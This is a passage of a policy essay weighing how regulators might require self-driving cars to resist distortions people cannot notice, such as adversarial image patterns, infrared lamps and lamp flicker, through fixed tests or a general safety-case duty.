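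Researchers also disagree about whether people can tell what a machine has mistaken a picture for. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that they often can. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that people's agreement with the machine was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of pictures and answers, the agreement fell nearly to chance. If they are right, the third premise has more support, since people don't share the machine's error and usually can't guess what it is.

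### One network in every car

A human lapse affects one car, but cars with the same software and cameras tend to respond to the same scene in the same way. Suppose an infrared lamp stops one model's cameras from reading the stop sign at a junction that 500 vehicles pass each day. If the vehicles all have human drivers, and one driver in a thousand overlooks the sign through inattention, a car will miss it about once every two days. If they are all driverless taxis of the affected model, all 500 could miss it each day.

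Average crash rates may be unreliable evidence of safety, because a fleet can drive millions of kilometres without meeting a particular distortion and then fail everywhere it appears. Supporters would add that regulators already treat a defect in a part used throughout a car model differently from one driver's mistake, and that a weakness in a neural network is more like the defective part.

The danger depends on how widely the distortion can spread. Dede and colleagues rate the risk of a cascade from altered signs and road markings as low, because these affect only the cars that pass them. They rate it as high for attacks over the internet, since one attack could affect a whole fleet in several countries. UN Regulation No. 155 already covers internet attacks. Natural distortion can also spread widely without an attacker. If a city replaced its traffic lights with lamps whose flicker a certain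 camera handles badly, every car with that camera would have the same problem at every set of lights.

Different makers' systems may also share some weaknesses, because developers often start from networks trained by a third party. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Gao tested how far failures carry over. The attack had access only to a sign detector's labels and confidence scores, and altered 200 road pictures over ten rounds. Across all rounds, the detector failed in 40.1% of 2,626 cases, nearly always by missing a sign. The failure rate rose from 27.3% in the first round to 60.6% in the tenth. Gao describes the changes as almost impossible to see, but did not test this on people.

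The same pictures also misled three other detectors more often than randomly altered pictures did, but the gap was much smaller than for the detector the attack targeted. A failure therefore seems to be shared fully within a fleet that runs one network, but only partly between makers. One advantage of a common network is that an engineer who finds the weakness can correct it in every car with a software update, which isn't possible with human drivers.

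### Nobody can report what nobody notices

Road safety depends partly on people reporting problems. If a sign falls over or a traffic light goes dark, somebody will usually ring the council or the police, and drivers slow down in the meantime. People can't report or slow down for a distortion that only cameras register. Dede and colleagues warn that people could fail to notice some alterations to signs and markings until an accident happens.

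Evidence may be scarce even after the car has failed. An investigator who visits the junction finds an ordinary stop sign, and whoever put up the infrared lamp may have taken it away. If the car ran the sign when the road was empty, there is no investigation. Supporters can therefore argue that monitoring cars after sale, which the general duties rely on heavily, works worst for this kind of failure. A test before sale would not depend on anyone noticing a failure on the road.

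This argument doesn't cover every attack. Yan and Yin observe that people easily identify physical attacks that use patches, and they treat making such attacks inconspicuous as a major unsolved problem. Most people would walk past a sticker on a sign without reporting it, but a road worker could remove it.

Cars can detect some of these errors themselves. Dede and colleagues list several countermeasures, including checking each sign against a digital map stored in the vehicle. If the map shows a stop sign that the camera misses, the car can slow down and send a report. They also recommend recording how the system reached its decisions, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. These measures weaken the detection argument as it applies to signs, which stay in one place, but they help much less with pedestrians, who aren't on any map.

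### Makers bear only part of the harm

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. A pedestrian injured by a driverless taxi did not buy the taxi, choose its software or agree to its risks. The maker may pay compensation and lose customers, but the victim, the hospital and other road users still bear some of the harm.

A carmaker that bears only part of the harm from a failure may leave out protection that is worth its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that better protection would cost €100 per car and prevent an average of €150 in harm over the car's life. If the maker expects to bear only €60 of that harm, through claims and lost sales, adding the protection would leave it €40 worse off, although society as a whole would gain €50. Liability law could raise the maker's share, depending on how courts treat tampering by a third party.

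Buyers can read a crash-test rating or try a car's brakes, but neither they nor passengers in a driverless taxi can inspect a network's resistance to faint patterns. A maker that spends heavily on robustness can't easily prove it to them, so a rival that spends nothing can make the same claims and sell at a lower price. Customers therefore can't be relied on to reward the safer product by paying more for it, as they would in many markets.

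A general duty only partly addresses this. Every maker must do some work, but the results go into a safety case that the public may never read and two authorities may judge differently. A single test with a pass mark would impose the same minimum cost on every competitor and give buyers a result they could understand. This is probably the best reason to prefer a fixed requirement to a general duty, because the arguments from shared failure and detection support either.

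The strength of the incentive problem is uncertain. A company that runs its own driverless taxis has more reason to act than a maker that sells cars and then has little to do with them, because it pays for its own crashes, depends on public permission to operate and could lose its whole business after one notorious failure. A pass mark can also misdirect effort, since a maker that only wants the certificate will prepare for the test and neglect distortions outside it.

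### The precedent of electromagnetic fields

Vehicle law already requires vehicles to withstand electromagnetic fields, which people cannot perceive. Radio masts, phones and power lines produce these fields along roads. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 10* (2019) covers electromagnetic compatibility, which means that a vehicle's electronics must neither disturb other equipment nor malfunction because of it. According to Interference Technology's *UNECE Regulation 10 Vehicle Radiated Emissions Immunity Testing*, a malfunction could cause a loss of control, false warnings to the driver or misleading signals to other road users.

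The immunity test for whole vehicles covers frequencies from 20 to 2,000 MHz. The field must reach 30 volts per metre over more than 90% of that range and at least 25 volts per metre throughout. Engineers run the vehicle at a steady 50 km/h and monitor its safety-related functions, none of which may deteriorate. The vehicle fails if, for example, its speed changes by more than 10%, its headlamps go out or its wipers stop.

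This regulation names a disturbance, sets a test and specifies a pass mark, which are all the elements of a fixed requirement. A maker cannot avoid the test by arguing that strong fields are rare. The test measures what the vehicle does, and the maker decides how to design the circuits. A robustness rule on this model would likewise test whether the car still stops at the sign, which is fairer than testing whether one network's output has changed.

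The precedent has limits, however. An electromagnetic field has only a few properties that matter, chiefly its frequency, strength and direction. A laboratory can test the frequencies in order, covering 20 to 2,000 MHz in about 460 steps of 1% each. Every car goes through the same sweep, and one that passes has been exposed to close to the full range of conditions the test is meant to cover.

No laboratory can test every faint pattern that could appear in a picture. If each number in the picture may change by at most 2/255, it can normally take five values, so even a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a count of permitted versions more than 105,000 digits long. A tester therefore has to search for a pattern that misleads one particular network. If the search fails, the network may be robust, or the search may have been poor and a better method could later find a pattern it missed.

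A fixed set of test pictures wouldn't solve the problem either. Gao's results suggest that patterns made for one network are much weaker against others, so a standard set would make most cars look more robust than they are. A proper search for patterns that fool a car requires access to its maker's network, and may have to be repeated after a major software update.

The rule would also be hard to keep up to date. UNECE's *Regulation No 10* (2012) contains the fourth series of amendments, in force from October 2011, and the sixth followed in October 2019. In the eight years between them, researchers discovered adversarial examples and fooled a classifier with stickers on a stop sign. The electromagnetic rules also need work before they suit driverless cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 10* describes a proposal for a seventh series that would revise the immunity provisions and address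 automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a March 2026 proposal to apply the regulation to vehicles with an automated driving system.

The analogy fits some unnoticed distortions much better than others. Infrared light varies in wavelength and intensity, lamp flicker in frequency and depth, and compression in level. A laboratory could sweep through these values much as it sweeps through radio frequencies, using the same procedure for every car. The precedent therefore gives good support to a fixed test for these distortions, but little to one for adversarial patterns, which are what most people have in mind when they talk about changes that fool a car and not a person.

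### Who asks for binding rules

Dede and colleagues want lifelong checks on robustness, and they want makers to carry out risk assessments specific to AI. Their first countermeasure for altered signs is to harden networks against adversarial examples. They don't set a perturbation budget or a pass mark. They write that the possible consequences should encourage makers to build in defences, which falls short of calling for a legal requirement. Their report carries a notice that it does not represent the European Commission's policy.

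JRC goes a little further in its brief. It expects that the rules on automated driving will need to change so that authorities properly assess AI for accuracy, robustness and cyber security before deployment, and it wants tests and audits to account for weaknesses specific to AI. It also accepts that these systems will probably never be perfectly correct, and suggests adding road signals that machines can read reliably. The brief shares three authors with the earlier report, so the two documents are not independent.

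Gao makes the most direct request, in a thesis supported by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Gao recommends adding specific provisions on adversarial robustness to UN Regulation No. 155, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers would have to evaluate adversarial robustness in depth before applying for type approval. This requirement would be binding, but Gao doesn't define the evaluation or the result needed to pass. RDW's support for the thesis also doesn't mean it endorses the recommendation.

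Hu and colleagues come closer to an actual test by tying the requirement to human judgement, and Germany and Japan also come closer by proposing thresholds for AI in vehicles.

None of these proposals is limited to changes that people cannot see. Gao's experiments included visible patches placed at random on signs, which caused the detector to fail in about 20% of cases. JRC demonstrated the danger with a sticker that made a recognition system classify a stop sign as an end-of-speed-limit sign.

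## The case against singling out unnoticed distortion

Opponents of a special rule for unnoticed distortion accept that misreading signs is dangerous, but they object to using human eyesight to decide which errors the law covers. They argue that attackers gain little from making a distortion invisible, and that a crash is just as bad whatever caused it. They add that a narrow rule would draw effort away from more common dangers, could delay cars that save lives, and would be easy to satisfy without making anyone safer. They think criminal courts and damages claims can deal with the remaining cases. These objections are strong against a rule on faint pixel patterns but much weaker against one on infrared light or flicker.

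### Attackers seldom need to hide

The best-known version of the argument comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who were responding to more than fifty papers that proposed defences against small changes to pictures, mostly giving security as the reason. Security engineers normally start with an attacker's goal and work out what the attacker must do to achieve it. Gilmer and colleagues did this for a range of real systems and found no convincing example of one where an attack would fail if a person could tell the altered input from the original.

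Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get the video past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture. A spammer writes each message from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. The match must stay watchable and the message readable, but neither attacker has to make an invisible change.

An attacker at a road junction has even more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could scratch the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. A subtle pattern takes expertise to make and may not work on the network in the actual car.

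One reply is that people will notice a visible change and report it. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, answers that nobody can monitor every input and that an attacker can wait until no one is watching. He thinks errors from visible changes matter just as much and may be more common. His answer is weaker once the attack is over, because an altered sign stays up and hundreds of people may pass it the next day. He still supports robustness research, but wants networks to resist both visible and invisible changes.

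Some evidence indicates that academic attacks are closer to practice than Gilmer and colleagues suggest. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their systems with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack. Each assumption held for at least some systems, although researchers often assumed attackers had more access than they really would. The survey covered industry generally, so it is only weak evidence about cars.

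### Easier ways to cause a crash

According to the substitution argument, making cars immune to faint patterns would leave the number of crashes about the same, because someone who wants a crash could instead remove a sign, dazzle a camera or drop an object on the road. Human drivers are exposed to the same sabotage, and the law does not require them to withstand it. It relies on few people wanting to kill strangers, and it punishes those who try.

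*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) applies similar reasoning to medicine. An attacker with enough access to alter a cancer scan undetected could more easily change the patient's record. In a car, someone who can rewrite every camera frame already has access to the vehicle's electronics and may be able to interfere with the brakes directly.

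The argument also applies to attackers who want to strand a car. Shen and colleagues list attacks that make a car detect an obstacle that isn't there or a traffic light that never turns green, but an attacker could strand the car with a real obstacle instead.

The limited evidence about real attackers is consistent with this. Raff and colleagues examined eight prominent cases of supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and found that many were purely academic or carried out without malice. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients, the mathematics behind most adversarial examples, to evade intrusion detection. None of this work is about cars, however, and driverless fleets have only recently become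 large enough to attract attackers.

The argument is incomplete, because an easier method makes a defence pointless only if nearly everyone whom the defence stops would switch to it. Car locks are worth having even though a thief can break a window, because some thieves won't go that far. People and self-driving cars also aren't equally exposed, since a missing sign endangers both but an infrared lamp endangers only the car. Borji concedes that illusions can fool people too, but notes that creating one takes skill, whereas a computer can often find an adversarial example in a single step.

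A better argument for opponents is that a requirement to handle missing signs could also cover unnoticed distortion without mentioning it. Gilmer and colleagues stress that a self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway. If its maker does this with a stored map and a cautious approach to junctions, the same measures help when a lamp or a pattern hides a sign from the camera. But the requirement would do little to protect a pedestrian whom the camera fails to detect.

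### When staying unnoticed pays

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. They treat these as advantages rather than necessities, since an attacker who can't make an invisible change can still make a visible one. The advantages could still be large for attacks on cars.

An unnoticed attack can do more harm than an obvious one if somebody repeats it or leaves it in place. Suppose 50 taxis of a susceptible model pass a junction each day, and running the stop sign there leads to a crash once in a thousand times. If someone removes the sign and the council replaces it the next day, the expected number of taxi crashes is 0.05. If an infrared lamp that makes the taxis miss the sign goes unnoticed for 60 days, the expected number is 3. Removing the sign would also affect everyone, whereas the lamp lets a person with a grudge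 against one taxi company, or a plan to extort money from it, endanger that company's cars while other traffic carries on normally.

Deniable attacks are a reason for a broader rule. An attacker who wants an innocent explanation needs something that looks ordinary, such as graffiti or the natural-looking advertisement that Borji mentions. People can see these, so a rule limited to distortions they can't see would not cover them.

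An attack on a whole fleet would most likely come through its software or data connections. An attacker with that much access could do worse than make faint changes to images. Faint changes would help mainly if the attacker could reach only the images, or if the company had people checking recordings by eye. Either situation is possible but rather unusual.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, partly dissented in it from his co-authors' argument that a network with more errors overall is easier to attack. He replied that the number of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His point supports the concern about a whole fleet sharing one weakness and undermines the comparison with ordinary sabotage, but it applies to visible patterns as much as to invisible ones.

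### Other uses for the same effort

Engineers working on faint patterns have less time to work on darkness, rain, glare and rare objects, which cars meet without any attacker. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians in T-shirts printed with road signs, and an experiment by Rosenfeld in which moving one object around a picture sometimes made a detector miss others. They don't estimate how many crashes these problems or faint patterns cause, so putting the everyday problems first is a judgement.

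Robust training often makes a network less accurate on ordinary pictures, which can help attackers. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and waits for the network to make a mistake on its own. Any defence that causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures makes this attack easier.

Raff and colleagues turn the trade-off into a formula. Let A be the ordinary network's accuracy, p the share of its inputs that attackers have altered, and z the accuracy lost by making the network robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary network, that the robust one does no worse on attacked inputs than on others, and that all errors cost the same. The error rates are then:

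ordinary network: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

robust network: 1 − A + z

The two networks are equally accurate when z = A × p, where A is the ordinary network's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that attackers have altered, and z is the accuracy the robust network gives up. If the ordinary network is 95% accurate and attackers have altered 1% of the inputs, the robust network can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, which would leave it 94.05% accurate. For road signs, 1% is surely far too high. If attackers alter one sign in a million, the robust network can lose only about 0.0001 of a percentage point.

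Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. In it, one robust network was better than an undefended one only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. Raff and colleagues accept that an error caused by an attack can be far more harmful, and in a car it probably would be. An ordinary miss may last a few frames and happen at an empty junction, while an attacker can choose a busy one and try to make the error persist. If one sign in a million is attacked and each resulting error does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises to nearly 0.1 of a percentage point. That is still small, but engineers might be able to stay within it for a single task such as reading signs.

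Despite the title of their paper, Raff and colleagues also make an exception that seems to include cars. They consider robust models most useful after a data theft, or when a company gives customers its model and a motivated attacker can take it apart. Their example is an antivirus program from which researchers extracted enough information to disguise malicious files. Privately owned self-driving cars and driverless taxis both carry their networks with them, but a taxi stays under its operator's control, so the exception fits it less well.

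Another reply is that makers may not have to choose. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Gilmer et al. (2019) argue that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted pictures are two forms of the same weakness, so reducing one should reduce the other. If so, work on faint patterns is less of a diversion than Gilmer's earlier paper implied. But they also recommend judging defences by their errors on noisy pictures, which are much easier to measure. An opponent could fairly conclude that a regulator should test for noise and leave out adversarial patterns.

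### Lives lost to delay

If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, any rule that keeps them off the road leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report from RAND, an American research organisation, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled American road deaths under 500 scenarios. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

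RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. RAND explored a range of conditions and found none in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term. It disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

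RAND's figures concern a general safety threshold, so they don't estimate the deaths a robustness rule would cause. The second scenario assumes a twenty-year delay. A test for infrared light that makers could pass within a few months would cause far fewer deaths, and lawmakers could avoid most of the delay by applying it only to later models. A high pass mark for adversarial patterns is more worrying, because makers might wait a long time for a network that passes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reports that progress on RobustBench, a public benchmark for robustness, has plateaued in recent years.

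The usual objection is that RAND assumed the early cars were already safer than people. Kalra had herself shown how hard this is to establish. In *Driving to Safety*, she and Paddock calculated that test cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, which would have taken the fleets of the time decades or even centuries. Litman (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Reality*, adds that a lower crash rate per mile may not reduce total crashes. If cars crash 10% less often per mile but people travel 12% more, total crashes rise slightly (0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008).

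The evidence for RAND's assumption has since improved, at least for one company. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026), Waymo reports 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But Waymo compiled the data itself, and its record doesn't show that a newcomer's cars are safe. Crash records are also weak evidence of resistance to attack if hardly anyone has attacked the cars.

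Supporters of a requirement can reply that going without one could also cause delay. Kalra warned that a backlash after a single crash could bring the industry to a halt and cause the greatest loss of life. Public trust is already low. In a survey cited by the Progressive Policy Institute, only 13% of American drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle. A fatal crash at a sign that people could read might well provoke such a backlash, though nobody knows how likely that is.

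### Tuning to the test

If a carmaker knows exactly which distortion a regulator will use, how strong it will be and how the laboratory will search for failures, it can train its network on those cases. The network's score will rise, but its resistance to everything else may stay the same or get worse. Gilmer and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target.

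Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, using the best defence then available. Its designers had trained it to resist changes of up to 0.3 to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and other researchers had failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background, which left the digits easy to read, and the defence failed every time. They also tried drawing a line at random across each picture, which typically produced an error within about six attempts.

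In other cases a defence passes because the test is poor. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that looked successful until other researchers searched for failures more skilfully. The defences had obstructed the standard search methods without removing the weakness. As far as anyone knows, their inventors honestly believed they worked. A carmaker with a launch date to meet would have even less reason to search harder for failures.

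Tuning is a bigger problem because vehicle regulations change slowly. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes research on vehicle perception as a game of cat and mouse, in which each new defence prompts an attack that gets round it.

Carmakers tune their products to every published test. This does no harm if the test covers most of the danger, as a sweep through infrared wavelengths and intensities could. It is a much more serious problem for adversarial patterns, which no laboratory can test exhaustively. Gilmer and colleagues suggest withholding some types of distortion from developers and using them only in the evaluation. A European approval authority might be able to do this, but secret tests would be hard to justify in the United States, where carmakers certify their own cars.

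### Punishing attackers and suing makers

Opponents can argue that existing law already deals with both the attacker and the maker. Someone who deliberately causes a fatal crash by altering a sign can face prosecution for homicide, just as if they had cut the brake lines.

Whether computer-crime law covers fooling a machine without breaking into it matters more when nobody gets hurt. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), by Ryan Calo, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the stop-sign stickers, examined this question under American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime, among other things, to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. A prosecutor could argue that a sticker transmits information to the car and impairs its system. A defence lawyer would reply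 that the camera did exactly what its designers intended and that the computer is undamaged.

Both readings of the Act cause problems. If it covers the sticker, it may also cover a researcher who tests a car without the maker's permission, or a person who wears make-up to avoid face recognition. If it doesn't, someone who makes cars run stop signs may be guilty of little more than vandalism as long as nobody is hurt. Calo and colleagues warn that the uncertainty could leave crimes outside the Act, distort companies' incentives to secure their systems and discourage useful security research.

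Even with clearer wording, criminal law would be poorly suited to unnoticed attacks. The police would have little evidence to help them find the attacker, and there would be no attacker to find if lamp flicker or compression caused the crash.

Product liability law works without a separate rule for distortions that people cannot see. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product and will apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its foreseeable use and any relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity.

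Under the directive, a maker also remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's act, such as tampering with a sign, together cause the harm. A cyclist hit by a car that ran a stop sign lit by an infrared lamp could therefore claim in full from the maker if the car was defective. A court could well decide that it was, since people are entitled to expect a car to stop at a sign that every driver can read. The claim would be harder to win if the attacker had broken into a well-protected camera system to plant a faint pattern.

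Makers can still escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. After years of published attacks on sign recognition, a maker could hardly claim that the general weakness was undiscoverable, but it might argue this about a new type of attack.

Proof will often be the main obstacle, since a cyclist who never noticed the lamp has no reason to mention it. The directive helps by letting courts order makers to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume a defect when one is at least likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, and requires them to presume one when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A fixed requirement on infrared light would therefore make the cyclist's claim much easier to prove,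 because a failed test could replace a long argument about what people are entitled to expect.

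## The case for a general duty to manage the risk

Supporters of a general duty want the law to make carmakers find the risks from distortion, control them and prove to an assessor that they have done so. The duty would cover faint patterns, infrared light, flicker and stickers, so nobody would have to decide which of them people can see. The law would not name specific distortions or set a pass mark. Supporters mainly argue that attackers invent methods faster than lawmakers amend regulations, that cars differ in how they perceive the road, and that carmakers change their software often. The main weakness is that the carmaker chooses the evidence and the assessor may not know enough to challenge it.

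The approach is spreading even where the law doesn't require it. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on topics for new voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. In the draft UN rules, as Sidley describes them, the overall claim is that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The maker breaks this down into smaller claims until it can support each one with a test, a measurement or an analysis. It also has to describe the operating domain, including the lighting. A maker that describes lighting only as day, dusk and night may never consider light that people can't see.

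Suppose a maker of driverless taxis wants to show that infrared light won't make its cars run stop signs. Part of its safety case might look like this invented example:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera hardly registers infrared light | A filter in front of the sensor blocks it | Laboratory measurements on new and aged filters, across a range of wavelengths and intensities | Filters may vary between batches, and some lamps may be stronger than those in the laboratory |
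| If the camera misses a stop sign, the car stops anyway | The stored map lists the sign, and the car stops if either the map or the camera shows one | 600 test-track approaches to signs hidden from the camera, with no missed stop | The map lacks new and temporary signs |
| The operator finds out if cameras keep missing a sign | Each car reports any mismatch between map and camera | A trial in which engineers covered 50 mapped signs and the operator received a report on every one | Cars can't report a sign that is missing from the map |

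The 600 successful approaches rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.5%. If the car misses a stop with probability p on each approach, the chance of no misses in n independent approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 600 approaches, that is 0.5%. A fleet that approached 1,000 hidden signs a year could therefore still miss about five stops.

An assessor should also ask whether the protections could fail together. Suppose the filter fails to protect the camera on 1 in 100 approaches to a sign lit by infrared, and the map lacks 1 sign in 50. If these failures are unrelated, the car misses 1 such sign in 5,000. But at roadworks, crews put up temporary signs near strong lamps. If the map lacks half of the signs there, the car misses 1 in 200, even if the filter works as well there as elsewhere.

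None of this evidence covers pedestrians, so the maker would need a separate claim for them, probably based on lidar. Most car lidars also use infrared light, so the assessor would have to ask whether the lamp could disturb the lidar as well as the camera.

### What the standards require

Makers building such a case can use several published standards to show an authority that their methods are sound, although the standards are not laws. Five of them are relevant to unnoticed distortion, and all five are on the reading list of the UN group on AI in vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

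ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. A camera may work as its designers intended and still fail to show a traffic light against a low sun. The standard would call the sun a triggering condition and the camera's limited ability to cope with it a functional insufficiency. The maker has to look for such combinations, estimate the risk, improve the design and test it again. It must also search for hazardous situations it doesn't yet know about. Lamp flicker and compression fit this standard well, although the maker sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

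ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers deliberate attacks. The maker lists what an attacker might target, works out possible routes, and rates the harm and feasibility of each attack. One way of rating feasibility considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. An infrared lamp at a public junction would probably score as fairly feasible, while a faint pattern that someone has to insert into the camera's data would score much lower. The maker then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. As under UN Regulation No. 155, the maker can justify leaving the network as it is.

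ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies safety engineering to AI components. It covers training data, testing and monitoring, and requires an argument that errors in a component's output will not make the vehicle behave dangerously. The analysis therefore includes the network's robustness, whereas a security assessment could focus on keeping attackers away from the network.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and testing a complete ADS at levels 3 and 4, including where cyber security affects safety. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is built most closely around the safety case. It gives makers long lists of topics to address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for how well the vehicle must drive.

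### Between safety and security

A carmaker can use both ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 and still fail to examine a distortion. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, while ISO/SAE 21434 deals with threats to a vehicle's electronic systems and their functions. An altered road sign does not fit easily into either. The safety team may regard it as an attack and leave it to the security team. The security team may reply that nobody has touched the car, and that misreading a sign is a limit of the camera software, which is the safety team's job.

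The division between safety and security can be artificial, as the infrared lamp shows. Many security cameras light their surroundings with infrared at night. If one happens to light a stop sign, the light is a triggering condition under ISO 21448, but if someone installs the same lamp to make self-driving taxis run the sign, it is a security threat. The car receives the same light in both cases and needs the same protection. A safety team that accounts for security cameras will therefore also protect against much of the deliberate attack, though an attacker can choose a stronger lamp and a worse position.

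Faint adversarial patterns have no such everyday counterpart, so the safety team is less likely to come across them. ISO/PAS 8800 partly addresses this problem because it starts from the AI component's wrong output, whatever caused it. ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 also help because they cover the whole vehicle. A maker that claims the whole car is acceptably safe can't omit a hazard merely because two departments disagree about who is responsible for it.

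But a safety case covers only the hazards someone has thought to include. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK proposed adding six organisational risks to the UN group's list in April 2026. One of them, the inadequate definition of roles, responsibilities and competencies, describes this problem well. An authority could address it by asking each maker to name the person responsible for distortions that arise outside the car.

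### Why leave the test open

Research on attacks moves much faster than vehicle law. If a regulator had chosen a test after Lu and colleagues' reassuring result on the altered stop signs, but before Eykholt and colleagues improved their attack, it would have chosen the wrong test. Under a general duty, a maker has to reconsider its safety case when it learns of a new attack, without waiting for lawmakers to amend a test.

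Another reason to leave the test open is that cars differ in design. Some have a separate network for reading signs and check its output against a detailed map. Others are "end-to-end" and use a single network for the whole task. According to a paper that Japan submitted to the UN drafting group in October 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, such cars depend less on detailed maps. A pass mark for sign recognition would make little sense for a car that never produces a list of signs.

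This is a reason not to test one network's output, but a test of whether the car stops would avoid the problem because it can be run on any design. The UN group's instructions for the next phase require proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. A test of whether a car stops at a sign under infrared light could meet both requirements.

When a maker retrains a network, earlier test results no longer show how it will behave. If every new version needed a two-week laboratory test and the maker released one each month, its cars would spend nearly half their time waiting for approval or running older software. A general duty lets the maker decide which evidence is still valid and repeat only the tests that the change affects. This saves time but gives the maker another judgement that it could make in its own favour.

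*Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a report by Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues from the French research project PRISSMA, gives some support for relying on audits when systems change constantly. It recommends general security audits for large computer systems such as traffic control centres, which are too complex and change too often to test exhaustively. But it says that testing all the interfaces of a single product, such as a sensor or an AI component, is feasible in a reasonable time. This reasoning supports auditing the company more than it supports leaving the camera untested.

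### The Dutch proposal

The Netherlands took the general duty furthest in a presentation for the UN group's October 2026 meeting in Tokyo. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the presentation proposed that carmakers have an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cyber security and software updates. The new system would regulate AI "through organizational processes rather than technical requirements". It would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring on the road.

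The proposal is meant to avoid both AI tests for specific products and a new approval each time a model changes. It draws on ISO 21448, ISO 26262 (the standard for faults in a car's electronics) and ISO/IEC 42001 (a general standard for managing AI). According to NEN (2026), the Dutch standards body, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system within an organisation.

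A management system could help with distortions that no department is clearly responsible for, since an auditor could check that somebody has been assigned to them. It could also require a maker to record why it retrained a network and what it tested afterwards. But such a system controls how a company works, and a well-run company can still build a fragile network. In the infrared example, an auditor might confirm that the maker has a procedure for choosing camera tests, follows it and keeps good records, without establishing whether the car stops at the sign.

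The proposal also departs from other positions in the same UN forum. Five months earlier, Germany and Japan had suggested test criteria and thresholds for AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum's 2024 considerations on AI called for a new certification after significant changes to certified functions, whereas the Dutch want to avoid re-approving updated models. The two positions could be compatible if the management system reliably separated minor updates from significant ones, but this is hard with neural networks. Gao's thesis, which the Dutch vehicle authority supported, had also called for a binding evaluation before approval.

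### Makers choose their own evidence

A company that wants to sell a car has an incentive to present evidence that favours the car. It could test its cameras with weak lamps, or count a stop as successful when the car halts just past the line. This need not be dishonest, since engineers who have spent years on a design tend to look for proof that it works.

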